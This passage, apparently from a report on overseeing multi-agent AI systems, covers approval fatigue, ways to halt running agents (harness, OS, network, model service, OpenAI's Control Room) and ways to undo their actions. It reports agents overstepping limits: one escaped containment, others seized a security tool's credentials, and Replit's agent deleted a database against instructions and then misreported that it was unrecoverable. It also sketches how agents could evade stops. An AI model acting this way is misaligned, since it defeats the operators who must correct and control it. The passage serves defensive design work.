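Completion rose in all four cases even though ResonAct flagged roughly half or more of the healthy runs. This may be partly because its interventions are mild, since guidance before the next turn leaves earlier work in place. Retries may explain more of the gain. In the sales test with Granite, 43 more tasks out of 600 were completed, and Chintada and colleagues report that 43 of 44 retries succeeded. They include no comparison with retries without a diagnosis, so it is unknown how much the diagnosis helps.

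The detection figures are also hard to interpret. They imply that around 70% of the sales runs counted as failures, but the agents completed 74% to 81% of the tasks unaided. "Failure" must therefore include problems that didn't prevent completion. IBM has added ResonAct to a preview of its agent platform, but only to detect problems. It plans to evaluate the corrections separately, which is sensible with false-alarm rates this high.

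### People as the last check

People would need about 50 hours to review the 1,009 alarms from the start of this section, at three minutes each. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewers would stop about one of the nine harmful actions. People reviewing alarms should do better because they have reason to expect trouble, but they may stop expecting it after a hundred false alarms in a row.

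Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users could avoid it either by setting up a sandbox, which needs new configuration for each new capability, or by turning off all the prompts, which is unsafe in most situations.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to Hyrax, a developer site that reported on Anthropic's data. A plan gives the user more to judge and comes up less often. But users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they spotted a danger.

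Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often. New users let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study in February 2026. A summary of the study on jc-aiwiki gives a figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Those users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They may have switched from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But they probably also set harder tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt, and the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

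A person can realistically watch an agent when a typical turn lasts 45 seconds, as it did in that study. This is much less realistic for the longest turns, which exceeded 45 minutes, or for thirty agents at once. Operators therefore have to decide what happens when nobody responds in time. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the default for severe alerts is a pause.

For the kettle order, requiring approval for every outside action would have produced 56 prompts, one for the purchase and 55 for the emails, and none would have looked dangerous. A single request to approve the plan could have read "5 kettles in stock, 60 orders waiting, buy 55". An owner who had seen five full cases in the warehouse that morning would have had a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

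## What does it take to stop a running system of agents?

An owner who notices the kettle mistake in time still has to stop the run, and closing one program isn't enough. Suppose the owner tries to stop it at 09:06, when 20 of the 55 emails have reached customers, 12 are waiting on the mail server, and the email agent has yet to write the other 23. If the owner stops only the ordering agent, all 35 remaining emails will still go out, because the email agent already has its instructions. If the owner stops all three agents, the mail server will still send its 12.

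### What a halt has to reach

A complete halt has to reach six things, and some of them keep working without any agent.

| Part | In the shop | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The ordering agent is about to request another purchase | The service that runs the model refuses its requests |
| Sub-agents | The email agent has 23 emails left to write | The operator stops every agent working on the job |
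| Queued tool calls | 12 emails are waiting on the mail server | Someone empties the queue |
| Scheduled jobs | A program will send reminders at six in the evening | Someone deletes the entry from the scheduler |
| Credentials | The supplier's website still accepts the agents' login | The supplier cancels the login |
| Copies elsewhere | Another email agent runs on a rented server | Someone finds the server and shuts it down |

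Computing centres dealt with part of this problem long before agents existed. Sigma2's *The Schrödinger job control facility* documents the commands for a chemistry package that splits large calculations into subjobs. One command ends the main process and its subjobs and removes them all from the queue. Other versions cancel a job that hasn't started, kill a running job but recover its output files, or kill it and abandon the files. The software can stop a whole job because it records which subjobs belong to it.

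Agents can start programs that no such record covers. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with email accounts and the ability to run commands, two agents got caught in a loop and left background jobs behind. A background job is an ordinary program, so it doesn't need the language model once it has started. An operator who ended the agents' conversation and saw no new messages could easily think everything had stopped.

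The order of the steps matters too. If the orchestrator treats each missing sub-agent as a crash and starts a replacement, an operator who shuts down the sub-agents first will never finish. Stopping the orchestrator first solves this but may leave its sub-agents running with nothing directing them. It is safer to block the creation of new agents, then freeze all the existing ones, and then decide which to shut down.

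Credentials can keep working after the agents that used them are shut down. Many services issue a temporary pass, called a token, and accept it until it expires without checking whether it is still valid. If a token lasts an hour and the owner shuts down the agent after ten minutes, anyone with a copy can use it for another 50 minutes. Tokens that last five minutes would reduce this to five minutes at most, but the agents would have to renew them twelve times an hour.

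Copies running elsewhere are the hardest to stop because the operator may not know they exist. The trace helps if it lists every agent the system started and where. It doesn't help with a copy that somebody made outside the system, or with a program on a machine whose owner won't cooperate.

### Where should the stop take effect?

An operator can enforce a stop in at least five places. Each one leaves something running.

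| Place | What happens | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | A message tells the agent to stop | Everything, if the agent disregards the message |
| The harness | The harness runs no more tool calls and starts no more turns | Programs the agent has already started |
| The operating system | The machine ends the agent's processes | Work on other machines |
| The network | A firewall blocks the agent's traffic | Anything the agent can do locally, such as deleting files |
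| The model service | The service refuses the agent's requests | Programs that don't need the model, and agents that use another model |

Instructions are the weakest place to put a stop control because they depend on the agent that the operator is trying to stop. Even a cooperative agent may lose track of them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, although further training helped. An instruction such as "stop if the owner objects" is still worth including at the start of a run, since it takes almost no effort, but operators should not rely on it in an emergency.

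The harness is a better choice for everyday stops because it can block the next tool call whatever the model writes. It also tracks what the agent was doing and can save the state of the run. But each harness controls only its own agent, and a team may have several harnesses on different machines. An agent with enough access to the machine might also be able to change the harness.

*Hard Stop* (2026) deals with enforcement in the operating system, which starts every program on a machine and can end one without its cooperation. Linux, for example, can put an agent's process in a group that automatically includes any process it starts, and then freeze or end the whole group at once. That would catch most background jobs, but it could miss a scheduled job, because the machine's scheduler starts that job later, outside the group. Operators can avoid this by running the agents in a separate virtual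 machine with its own scheduler and shutting down the whole virtual machine.

Cutting the network is useful when the main danger is to outsiders. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI redesigned its controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not be enough to give an agent unauthorised internet access (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). But a firewall doesn't affect anything the agents have already placed outside it. In the shop, it would prevent further purchases, but the reminder program would still be ready to run as soon as somebody restored the connection.

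The model service has the widest reach of the five, because fifty agents on fifty machines may all depend on one service and be unable to decide on a next step without it. A small business can use this too. The kettle shop presumably rents its model from an AI company, so it could stop all its agents by cancelling its access key from a phone.

It is sensible to combine stops that fail for different reasons. If two stops each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But if both wait for an order from the same monitor, one lost message makes both fail, so the second stop adds much less protection than this calculation suggests.

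### An alarm that worked and a shutdown that didn't

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a research run within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

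Detection took up at most 15 minutes of the damage window, acknowledgement took 3 and the stop took about 150, so roughly 90% of the window came after a person had seen the alert. In July, detection took up 98% of the window that began when agents regained internet access. OpenAI had become much faster at noticing trouble, and the stop was now the slowest stage. At the pace of the earlier example, 50 agents would make 30,000 tool calls in 150 minutes.

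Since August, OpenAI had expected staff to pause an activity that set off a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Severe alerts were those about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the September alert counted as severe, the run ended about two hours after the deadline.

The rule is still a good one because it settles what to do when staff are unsure. Suppose one of 20 severe alerts is real, and staff can clear 16 of the 19 false ones within half an hour. They would then pause four activities, three of them needlessly. If they had to prove that an alert was real before pausing anything, they would avoid those three pauses but might leave the harmful run going while they argued about it. Three needless pauses seem acceptable when the alternative is another break-in.

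But a deadline for the decision doesn't guarantee that the stop will work. An acknowledgement shows that somebody has seen an alert, and that person may reasonably assume that the software has already ended the run. The times alone don't show whether this happened in September. A simple safeguard would be to require confirmation from the component that enforces the stop. If the model service is still answering requests from the run a minute after the order, the system should page someone again to say that the shutdown has failed.

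On 2 September, OpenAI told two members of the US Congress that it was still building automatic shutdown, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. In the meantime, shutdown depended on people. The September run suggests a risk that, during the changeover, people will rely on automation before it is dependable.

### How Control Room stops a model

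In November, OpenAI described the central system it now uses to track and stop research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* lists the kinds of work connected to it, including data processing and the runs in which agents generate material for training and evaluation. A stop takes effect at the model service. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, sets out the steps:

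1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in a job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from its model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If the job is marked as stopped, the engine refuses the request.

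The agent doesn't have to agree to any of this or know about it. It needs a new model output for each decision, so it can't get past the check by ignoring a message. The operator also doesn't need to find every machine the agents are using, as long as all their requests go through the engine under the right job number. This is another reason to record the job with every action.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engine caches, or temporarily stores, the results of its permission checks to avoid repeating them. For example, if the engine checks at 09:00:05 whether a job may run and gets a "yes", it reuses that answer until 09:00:40. If the order to stop arrives at 09:00:10, a request at 09:00:30 still goes through. A request at 09:00:41 triggers a new check, and the engine refuses it.

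Without a cache, a job that makes ten requests a second would need 350 permission checks in 35 seconds instead of one. That would put a heavy load on Control Room and could slow every job. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate. OpenAI could shorten the delay by caching permissions for less time, or by having Control Room notify the engines as soon as a job loses its permission.

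A single destructive command may take less than a second to run, so even 35 seconds can be too long. Control Room therefore can't replace a blocking monitor that checks such commands before they run.

### If Control Room itself breaks

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all the requests it governs until it is working again. Failing open would instead let every job continue with no working way to stop it.

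Failing closed can disrupt work. If Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, it would be down for nearly nine hours a year, and no job under this rule could get model output during those hours. An operator might accept that for experimental research but hesitate over agents that schedule hospital staff. Failing closed seems clearly right for research on highly capable models, partly because it removes a reason for agents to attack the system, since an agent that disabled it would cut off its own model. Such an attack is plausible because agents in the July incident had obtained credentials for the security tool that raised the alert.

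This protection doesn't cover the case where Control Room is working but the monitor that should send it orders is broken. No order arrives, so the engines keep answering. One solution is to make permission expire unless the monitor regularly renews it. If the monitor had to confirm every minute that it was still reading a job, the job would stop within about a minute of the monitor failing. This wouldn't help if the monitor was running but missed the bad behaviour, because it would still renew the permission.

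Control Room also has a limited scope. The fail-closed rule covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models (its most capable ones), and 凤凰网 reports that the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services use a separate, more centralised design with their own means of taking a model out of service. Because Control Room acts on requests for model output, refusing one doesn't by itself end a background program, empty a mail queue or cancel a stolen password. Those steps require the operating system, the service that holds the queue and the service that issued the password, respectively.

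### The harm a halt can do

Halting a run at the wrong moment can create a new problem. Suppose the ordering agent has bought 55 kettles but hasn't yet entered the purchase in the shop's records. If the owner halts it now, the next run will find no order on file and may buy another 55. The danger is greatest when several changes have to happen together, such as taking money out of one account and putting it into another.

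Ordinary software handles this with safe stopping points. The system takes on no new work, finishes the step in progress, saves its state and then stops. Whether to wait for such a point depends on a comparison:

wait if harm per minute × minutes to the safe point < harm from stopping halfway

Agents in the same run may need to be stopped differently, some immediately and others after finishing a step. Suppose a shop's email agent has 23 emails left to write, and each mistaken one costs the shop £2 in lost goodwill. Halting it immediately saves up to £46. The ordering agent needs ten seconds to record its purchase and does no further damage in that time. Halting it before then risks a duplicate order, which would cost £1,100. The owner should halt the email agent at once and let the ordering agent finish.

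This reasoning assumes that the agent will use the extra time as intended. If the operator suspects that an agent is working against them, a grace period also gives it time to do more damage or hide what it has done. In that case, the harness should save the state itself, without giving the agent another turn. Actions that have already taken effect, such as the 20 delivered emails, have to be repaired afterwards however the operator stops the run.

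A halt can also hurt people who depend on the agents' work. Bhakti Pitre, who manages AI security products at the software company ServiceNow, argues that a kill switch is more than an on-off button (Anthony, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, 2026). An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. An agent allowed to give 10% discounts should be shut down if someone manipulates it into giving 100%. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells software that maps agents to the business processes relying on them. Still, such a map would be useful in an emergency, when nobody has time to find out which other departments use an agent.

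The discount example also shows that the operator may not need to shut the agent down completely. A shop could remove the agent's ability to set prices and let it keep answering questions about delivery, which would be reasonable if the fault affected only discounts. But a person who can manipulate an agent into giving everything away may have manipulated it in other ways too, so the shop should also block its access to customers' records until someone has investigated.

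### Stopping part of the system

A partial stop, such as pausing a single session or using one of MI9's milder containment levels, limits the damage from a false alarm.

Sometimes an operator knows that something is wrong but can't tell which agents are responsible. OpenAI faced this after the Hugging Face incident. It paused frontier models in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, whether or not they had misbehaved. Selecting runs by what they can do is crude, but it doesn't require the operator to judge what each agent intended. OpenAI then restored a more limited way to execute code and examined each workload before letting it resume.

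Restarting took far longer than stopping. On 18 August, four weeks after staff had found the Hugging Face credentials, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, then an unreleased model, were still paused because they had yet to meet the new security requirements. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the new environments. It said the engineering was costly and the delays to its research were great. An organisation that expects a halt to be this disruptive may hesitate to order one, which is a good reason to plan the restart in advance.

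Stopping only part of a system is harder when agents share work. If the shop's owner isolates the email agent, the ordering agent may detect that customers are still waiting and start another email agent, which is a reasonable fix given the information it has. The owner should therefore revoke permission to email customers for every agent on the job, including any that join later.

Shared credentials make it hard to stop one agent without disrupting others. If thirty email agents use one mail login, cancelling it to stop one agent also cuts off the other 29 from email. A separate login for each job would let the owner stop a faulty job and leave the rest working, but someone would have to manage more logins. Isolating an agent also requires different products to work together, because an agent may use a laptop, a company network and an outside service in one run. Pitre points out that no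 single provider sees all these layers.

### Do products have a stop button?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products based largely on public documentation, found several that act on their own but have no documented way to stop them during a run. Some business platforms only let customers stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Undocumented stop functions may exist, and products have changed since the survey. But customers can't plan to use an undocumented function in an emergency, and people will be reluctant to use a switch that stops everything.

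Having a stop button also doesn't guarantee that it stops every part of the system. It might end the conversation on the screen while a background job keeps running, or stop the orchestrator while its sub-agents finish their work. Buyers should ask for a list of what the button stops and how long each part takes to stop.

Governments can also intervene, but much more slowly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, Constantin reports. This power could help when a product has a persistent fault, but it would not have helped on 20 September, when the model was in an internal research run and action had to come within minutes to be useful.

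An operator can test most of this with a drill. The shop's owner could set up a harmless run with a sub-agent, a queued email to the owner's own address, a scheduled job and a background program that writes the time to a file every second. The owner would press stop, note when each one ends, and then check whether the supplier login still works. If the file is still growing after five minutes, the stop function has missed the background program. The drill should include a second test with the monitor switched off, because an automatic shutdown may depend on a command that the monitor can't send when it is off.

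## Can what agents have done be undone?

Stopping the kettle run at 09:06 leaves the shop with 55 kettles on order and 20 customers who believe their kettles will be late. The warehouse already had enough kettles for everyone, so the order was unnecessary and the emails were all wrong. The owner can repair some of this completely, some at some expense, and some hardly at all.

### Three classes of action

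An action is reversible if the operator can restore exactly what was there before. It is compensable if a further action can offset it at an acceptable cost, and irreversible if neither is possible.

| Class | Typical example | In the shop | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An edit to a file under version control | The purchase entry in the shop's own records | Restore the earlier version |
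| Compensable | An order that the supplier allows customers to cancel | The 55 kettles | Cancel, and pay any fee |
| Irreversible | An email that someone has read, or leaked data | The 20 emails | Send a correction, which doesn't erase the first message |

The stock agent made the mistake but changed nothing, so the other two agents have to undo its effects. The ordering agent has to cancel the purchase, and the email agent has to write to the 20 customers. Somebody has to correct the count before either starts. If the ordering agent cancels while its context still contains "five kettles", it will find 55 unfilled orders and may buy 55 kettles again.

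Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system's earlier state exactly. The system must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its operator must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible, 31 as fully restorable, and the rest as compensable or hard to recover.

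Those labels are drafts and may be too optimistic. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. The labels also count each tool once, though an agent may call a harmless tool far more often than a dangerous one.

A label that marks a tool as reversible or irreversible can't be right for every use of it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored a draft in a plain text box, while Safari returned an empty box. Undoing can go wrong even in version control. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the instruction to undo the last change removed the colleague's change from the current version history and left the agent's there, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

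### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported that it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from those that live applications use.

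The deletion could be reversed only because Replit's platform had kept a copy that the agent hadn't destroyed. The agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, so operators should test what they can restore, preferably before an emergency. Separating the databases is better protection than relying on backups, because a restored backup normally lacks whatever people entered after it was made.

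### Checkpoints and the domino effect

With a single agent, the harness can return to the latest checkpoint before the mistake. With several, restoring one agent can contradict the others, because they may have received messages that the restored agent, in its earlier state, has not yet sent. One rollback then forces another, which can force a third, until the whole system is back at the beginning. Brian Randell called this the domino effect in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975).

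Suppose each agent in the shop has a saved starting state from 09:00 and its harness saves one checkpoint later:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The ordering agent asks the stock agent for a count |
| 09:03 | The stock agent's harness saves a checkpoint |
| 09:04 | The stock agent replies "five kettles" |
| 09:05 | The ordering agent buys 55 kettles and instructs the email agent |
| 09:06 | The harnesses of the ordering agent and the email agent save checkpoints |

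When the owner finds the mistake, the stock agent returns to its 09:03 checkpoint, just before its bad reply. The ordering agent's 09:06 checkpoint contains that reply, so the ordering agent has to go back to 09:00. This erases the question it asked the stock agent at 09:02. The stock agent's checkpoint contains that question, so the stock agent has to go back to 09:00 too. The email agent's checkpoint contains an instruction from the ordering agent that has also been erased, so the email agent has to go back to 09:00 as well, and none of the checkpoints the harnesses saved can be used.

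Harnesses can avoid this by coordinating their checkpoints, for instance with the snapshot algorithm, so that the saved states are consistent with each other. The agents then roll back to their checkpoints together, so even agents that did nothing wrong lose work.

Another solution is to let only one agent change anything at a time. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply it to a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems. The agents that detect and diagnose a fault can only read. A repair agent and an undo agent can make changes, but never at the same moment. Before each repair, the system records the current state and a severity score:

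severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity score ends no higher than it started, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, latest first. A repair may therefore make things worse for a while. In one of the paper's illustrations, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade ends at 30, and the undo agent returns the system to 15.

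All of this depends on being able to reverse every command. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues tested three versions on 13 simulated cloud faults, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
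| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts, undoing each failure first | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

This is good evidence that undoing helps, because the last two versions both retry and differ only in whether they clean up first. Failed repairs apparently left the system harder to fix. But the test covered only 13 faults, and a newer model might need fewer attempts. In a second test STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 faults, but in eight of that test's problems the artificial fault disappeared when the agents restarted the affected components. A lasting fault, such as a wrong setting, would have come back after the restart.

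STRATUS also works in a setting where software measures the damage. The kettle order would have raised no alert and broken no guarantee, so a system like this would not have undone it. If the shop's thirty email agents had to take turns, the owner would lose most of the benefit of having thirty.

### Holding back output

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what has already reached the supplier or the customers. Designers of fault-tolerant systems therefore hold back any output until the state it depends on is safe, meaning that the system will never have to roll back past that state. If the only danger is a crash, a state is safe as soon as it is saved to disk. But a saved state can also contain an agent's mistake, so here a person or a program has to check it too. In the shop, the 55 emails would wait until the purchase and the count behind it had passed a check.

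*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a harness. An agent's changes to files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Emails and other outside actions go into an outbox. At the end of the task, a program examines the changes and actions together, including which earlier results each action came from, and then releases or discards all of them.

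The test used 45 tasks whose steps were reasonable individually but harmful in combination, such as reading a log that contained a password and then messaging a summary of it to colleagues. Without protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. It also rolled back failed work in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could then resume in all 15 checks.

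The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the tasks from five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. The 15 resume checks covered only five scripted failures. The experiment shows that holding output works when the final check includes a rule for the hazard. Cordon has no rule about units on stock figures, so it would probably have released the kettle emails from the outbox with everything else.

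Holding output can also stall the work. While the purchase is waiting in an outbox, the supplier can't confirm it, so the ordering agent has no delivery date to give the email agent. The agents can wait, or write the emails without the date. Neither is practical for a job that lasts days and depends on many outside replies.

### Sagas

*Sagas* (Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, 1987) proposes dividing a long job, called a saga, into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairing every step with a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system carries out the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

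| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve £1,100 in the shop's budget | Release whatever is left |
| 2 | Order 55 kettles | Cancel the order, for a £55 fee |
| 3 | Book a delivery slot at the warehouse | Cancel the slot |
| 4 | Email 55 customers | Email a correction to everyone who received the message |

The method assumes that a failed step leaves nothing behind, but at 09:06 the fourth step has already reached 20 people. The harness should therefore treat each email as a step of its own. After emptying the mail queue, it would:

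1. send 20 corrections,
2. cancel the delivery slot,
3. cancel the order and pay the £55,
4. release the remaining £1,045.

The reverse order matters because later steps rely on earlier ones. If the harness released the money first, another job could spend all of it before the supplier took its fee. The shop ends up in an acceptable state but not its original one, because it is £55 poorer and 20 customers have received two emails.

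Because each step takes effect immediately, other agents can act on it before the saga reverses it. For example, if the weekly restocking job checks the records at 09:06, it may count the 55 kettles on their way and buy none. Cancelling the order then leaves the shop short, and nothing in the saga table corrects that. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem and notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

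*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of language-model agents. Its main example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight to Berlin, then returns to planning. It also keeps a log, separate from the agents, of what they have done, which bookings depend on which, and what each cancellation requires.

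The experiments tested the log more than the cancellations. They used four scheduling puzzles, two of which changed partway through. In one, Pat had reached the airport at 12:40 to collect friends, and an accident at 13:00 then tripled travel times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat setting off for the airport at 13:05, although he had already made that journey. An unalterable record of completed actions is a sensible remedy for that error. But Chang and Geng report no success rates, and none of the experiments required cancelling a real booking. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, although they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 model as feasible.

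A saga needs a compensating action for every step, and systems differ in what they do when one is missing. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs each tool call and looks up its compensating action after a failure. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default seems dangerous because tools with irreversible effects have no compensating action either. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unknown tool as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but is safer when the guess is wrong.

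### What the agents still have in memory

Suppose the owner restores the shop's records, cancels the order and restarts the agents. The phrase "five kettles" may still be in the ordering agent's context, the email agent's instructions and any notes the agents saved for later sessions. A language model's memory of a run is text that the harness supplies at each step, so the harness can restore it as exactly as a file, but it has to find every copy, including summaries that no longer contain the original words.

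Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied came from a wrong decision or an invented fact, which restoring a file would not correct. Sending a correction to the other agents may not be enough either, since Xie and colleagues found that agents almost never gave up a false claim by themselves. It is more reliable to return each agent that read the message containing the error to its state before that message arrived. The trace shows which agents those are if it records what each step relied on.

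Restoring an agent's memory creates the opposite danger. If the ordering agent goes back to 09:04, its context no longer includes the purchase, but the supplier still has the order, so the agent may buy another 55 kettles. Wang and colleagues found several 2026 papers that demonstrate this repetition when the harness doesn't record which outside actions have already taken effect. They describe Planarian, a system that saves local state, records a compensating action for each remote change, and carries out those actions during a rollback. The rollback works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed.

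An agent that forgets everything may also repeat its mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a tool for requesting a return to an earlier state. The tool restores the files and the rest of the environment, but the agent receives a short lesson about what went wrong. The tool accepts only a reason, so an agent can't use the request itself to change anything. For the kettle run, the lesson would be "the warehouse counts in cases of twelve". The owner would still have to check that it was true, because a wrong lesson would survive the rollback.

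Few systems can do all of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes between undoing a stored memory, a partly finished job and an effect on the outside world, and calls rollback the rarest capability in the area. It notes that two widely used tests of agents check whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

### A rerun may not repeat itself

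Ordinary programs usually do the same thing again when given the same input, but an agent restarted from a perfect checkpoint may act differently because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random. If the agent had a 95% chance of making the same choice at each of 20 steps, it would repeat the whole run only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Removing the randomness helps, but *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial model providers don't contractually guarantee identical output. Circumstances may also have changed since the checkpoint, for example if a customer has cancelled.

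Variation between runs is useful when the agent needs a new plan, as in STRATUS, but it is a problem when the harness has to rebuild an earlier state by replaying messages. It also makes it harder for the owner to tell whether a fix worked, because a single successful rerun might be luck. The harness can reproduce the steps before the correction by replaying the model's stored outputs instead of calling the model again, but everything after the correction will be new.

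A retry is riskiest when nobody knows whether the first attempt succeeded. Suppose the supplier accepts the order, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The ordering agent sees an error, tries again and buys 110 kettles. Sah and colleagues introduced this fault in 12 simulated tasks, such as renewing a subscription. Without the fault, two small open models completed 83.5% of runs. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying produced a duplicate action in 53% of trials.

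Services can prevent duplicates if each request carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. The researchers tested this with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2:

| Method after a lost confirmation | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Try again | 21.5% |
| Try again with a key, where the service supports keys | 33.2% |
| Try again with a key, after adding support to every service | 97.2% |

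The obstacle was therefore mostly the services, not the models. A supplier that ignores the key will deliver 110 kettles however capable the agent is. If a service doesn't support the key, the harness can check whether an action has already happened before repeating it. On four of the tasks, this check raised recovery from 43.1% to 75.0%. When the fault came partway through a change with several parts, the check recovered only 25.9% of cases, and plain retrying recovered none.

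Keys can also fail to prevent duplicate orders when an agent reruns a task. Sah and colleagues calculate each key from the task and the details of the request, so if an agent changes its order to 54 kettles on the second attempt, the key changes too and the supplier treats the request as a new order. A harness should store the original request and resend it unchanged, without calling the model again. The experiments didn't include faults during compensating actions, so they don't show how often a saga would fail while undoing earlier steps.

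All of these tests used simulated services or small test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a broader review of reliability research, found only one study with evidence from agent applications in real use.

### Waiting or rehearsing instead

Much of the interest in undoing agents' actions began with *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which argued that people can judge an action's result more easily than they can judge the code that will perform it. The paper's open-source system, the Gorilla Execution Engine, therefore runs the action first and lets the user reverse it afterwards. For instance, the software could save a copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the system limits the possible damage through permissions. A user might let an agent order pizza but not use a bank account.

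The argument is reasonable for a file edit, because the user can see the result and restore the old version. It is much weaker when the result appears later. The kettle order looked fine at 09:06, and the surplus would have become obvious only on delivery, perhaps after the supplier had stopped accepting cancellations.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services state such deadlines. Each reply would include instructions for undoing the action and the deadline for doing so, and services in a chain would pass on the earliest deadline. If the supplier allows 60 minutes for a cancellation but its delivery company allows only 20, the shop has 20 minutes to cancel. A monitor that takes half an hour to raise an alarm would then be too slow for the operator to cancel the order.

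An operator can create a similar period by delaying the action. The delay is worthwhile if:

cost of waiting < chance the action is bad × chance of catching it in time × harm avoided

Suppose 2% of the shop's email batches are wrong, a monitor catches 71% of those within ten minutes, and a wrong batch costs £110 in lost goodwill. Holding each batch for ten minutes then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.71 × £110 = £1.56 per batch. Customers waiting for a kettle would hardly notice the delay, so the owner should hold the emails. An agent that trades shares could lose far more than £1.56 by waiting ten minutes.

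Waiting for a person's approval is more disruptive. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded harmless runs and found that their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request. Because people approve such requests so readily, delaying emails automatically and asking only about large purchases would probably protect the shop better.

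Simulation lets an operator see some of an action's effects without causing them. STRATUS tells its agents to try commands in a mode that reports errors but changes nothing, where the cloud software offers one. ToolEmu, an earlier system, has a language model imitate the tools so that developers can look for dangerous behaviour before release. *POLAR* (2026) describes a check that runs before each action and looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. The check uses the system's information about the current state and doesn't simulate everything that would follow.

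These methods can show that a command would delete 4,000 files, because the files can be counted. They are less useful when the effect depends on how a supplier or customer responds, which the simulator can only predict. They also repeat any mistake in the agent's information. A rehearsal of the kettle run that started from the stock agent's reply would have shown a successful purchase and 55 polite emails. It would have exposed the error only if it had included the real warehouse, where 60 kettles were already on the shelves when the delivery arrived.

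## Who can intervene when agents have different owners?

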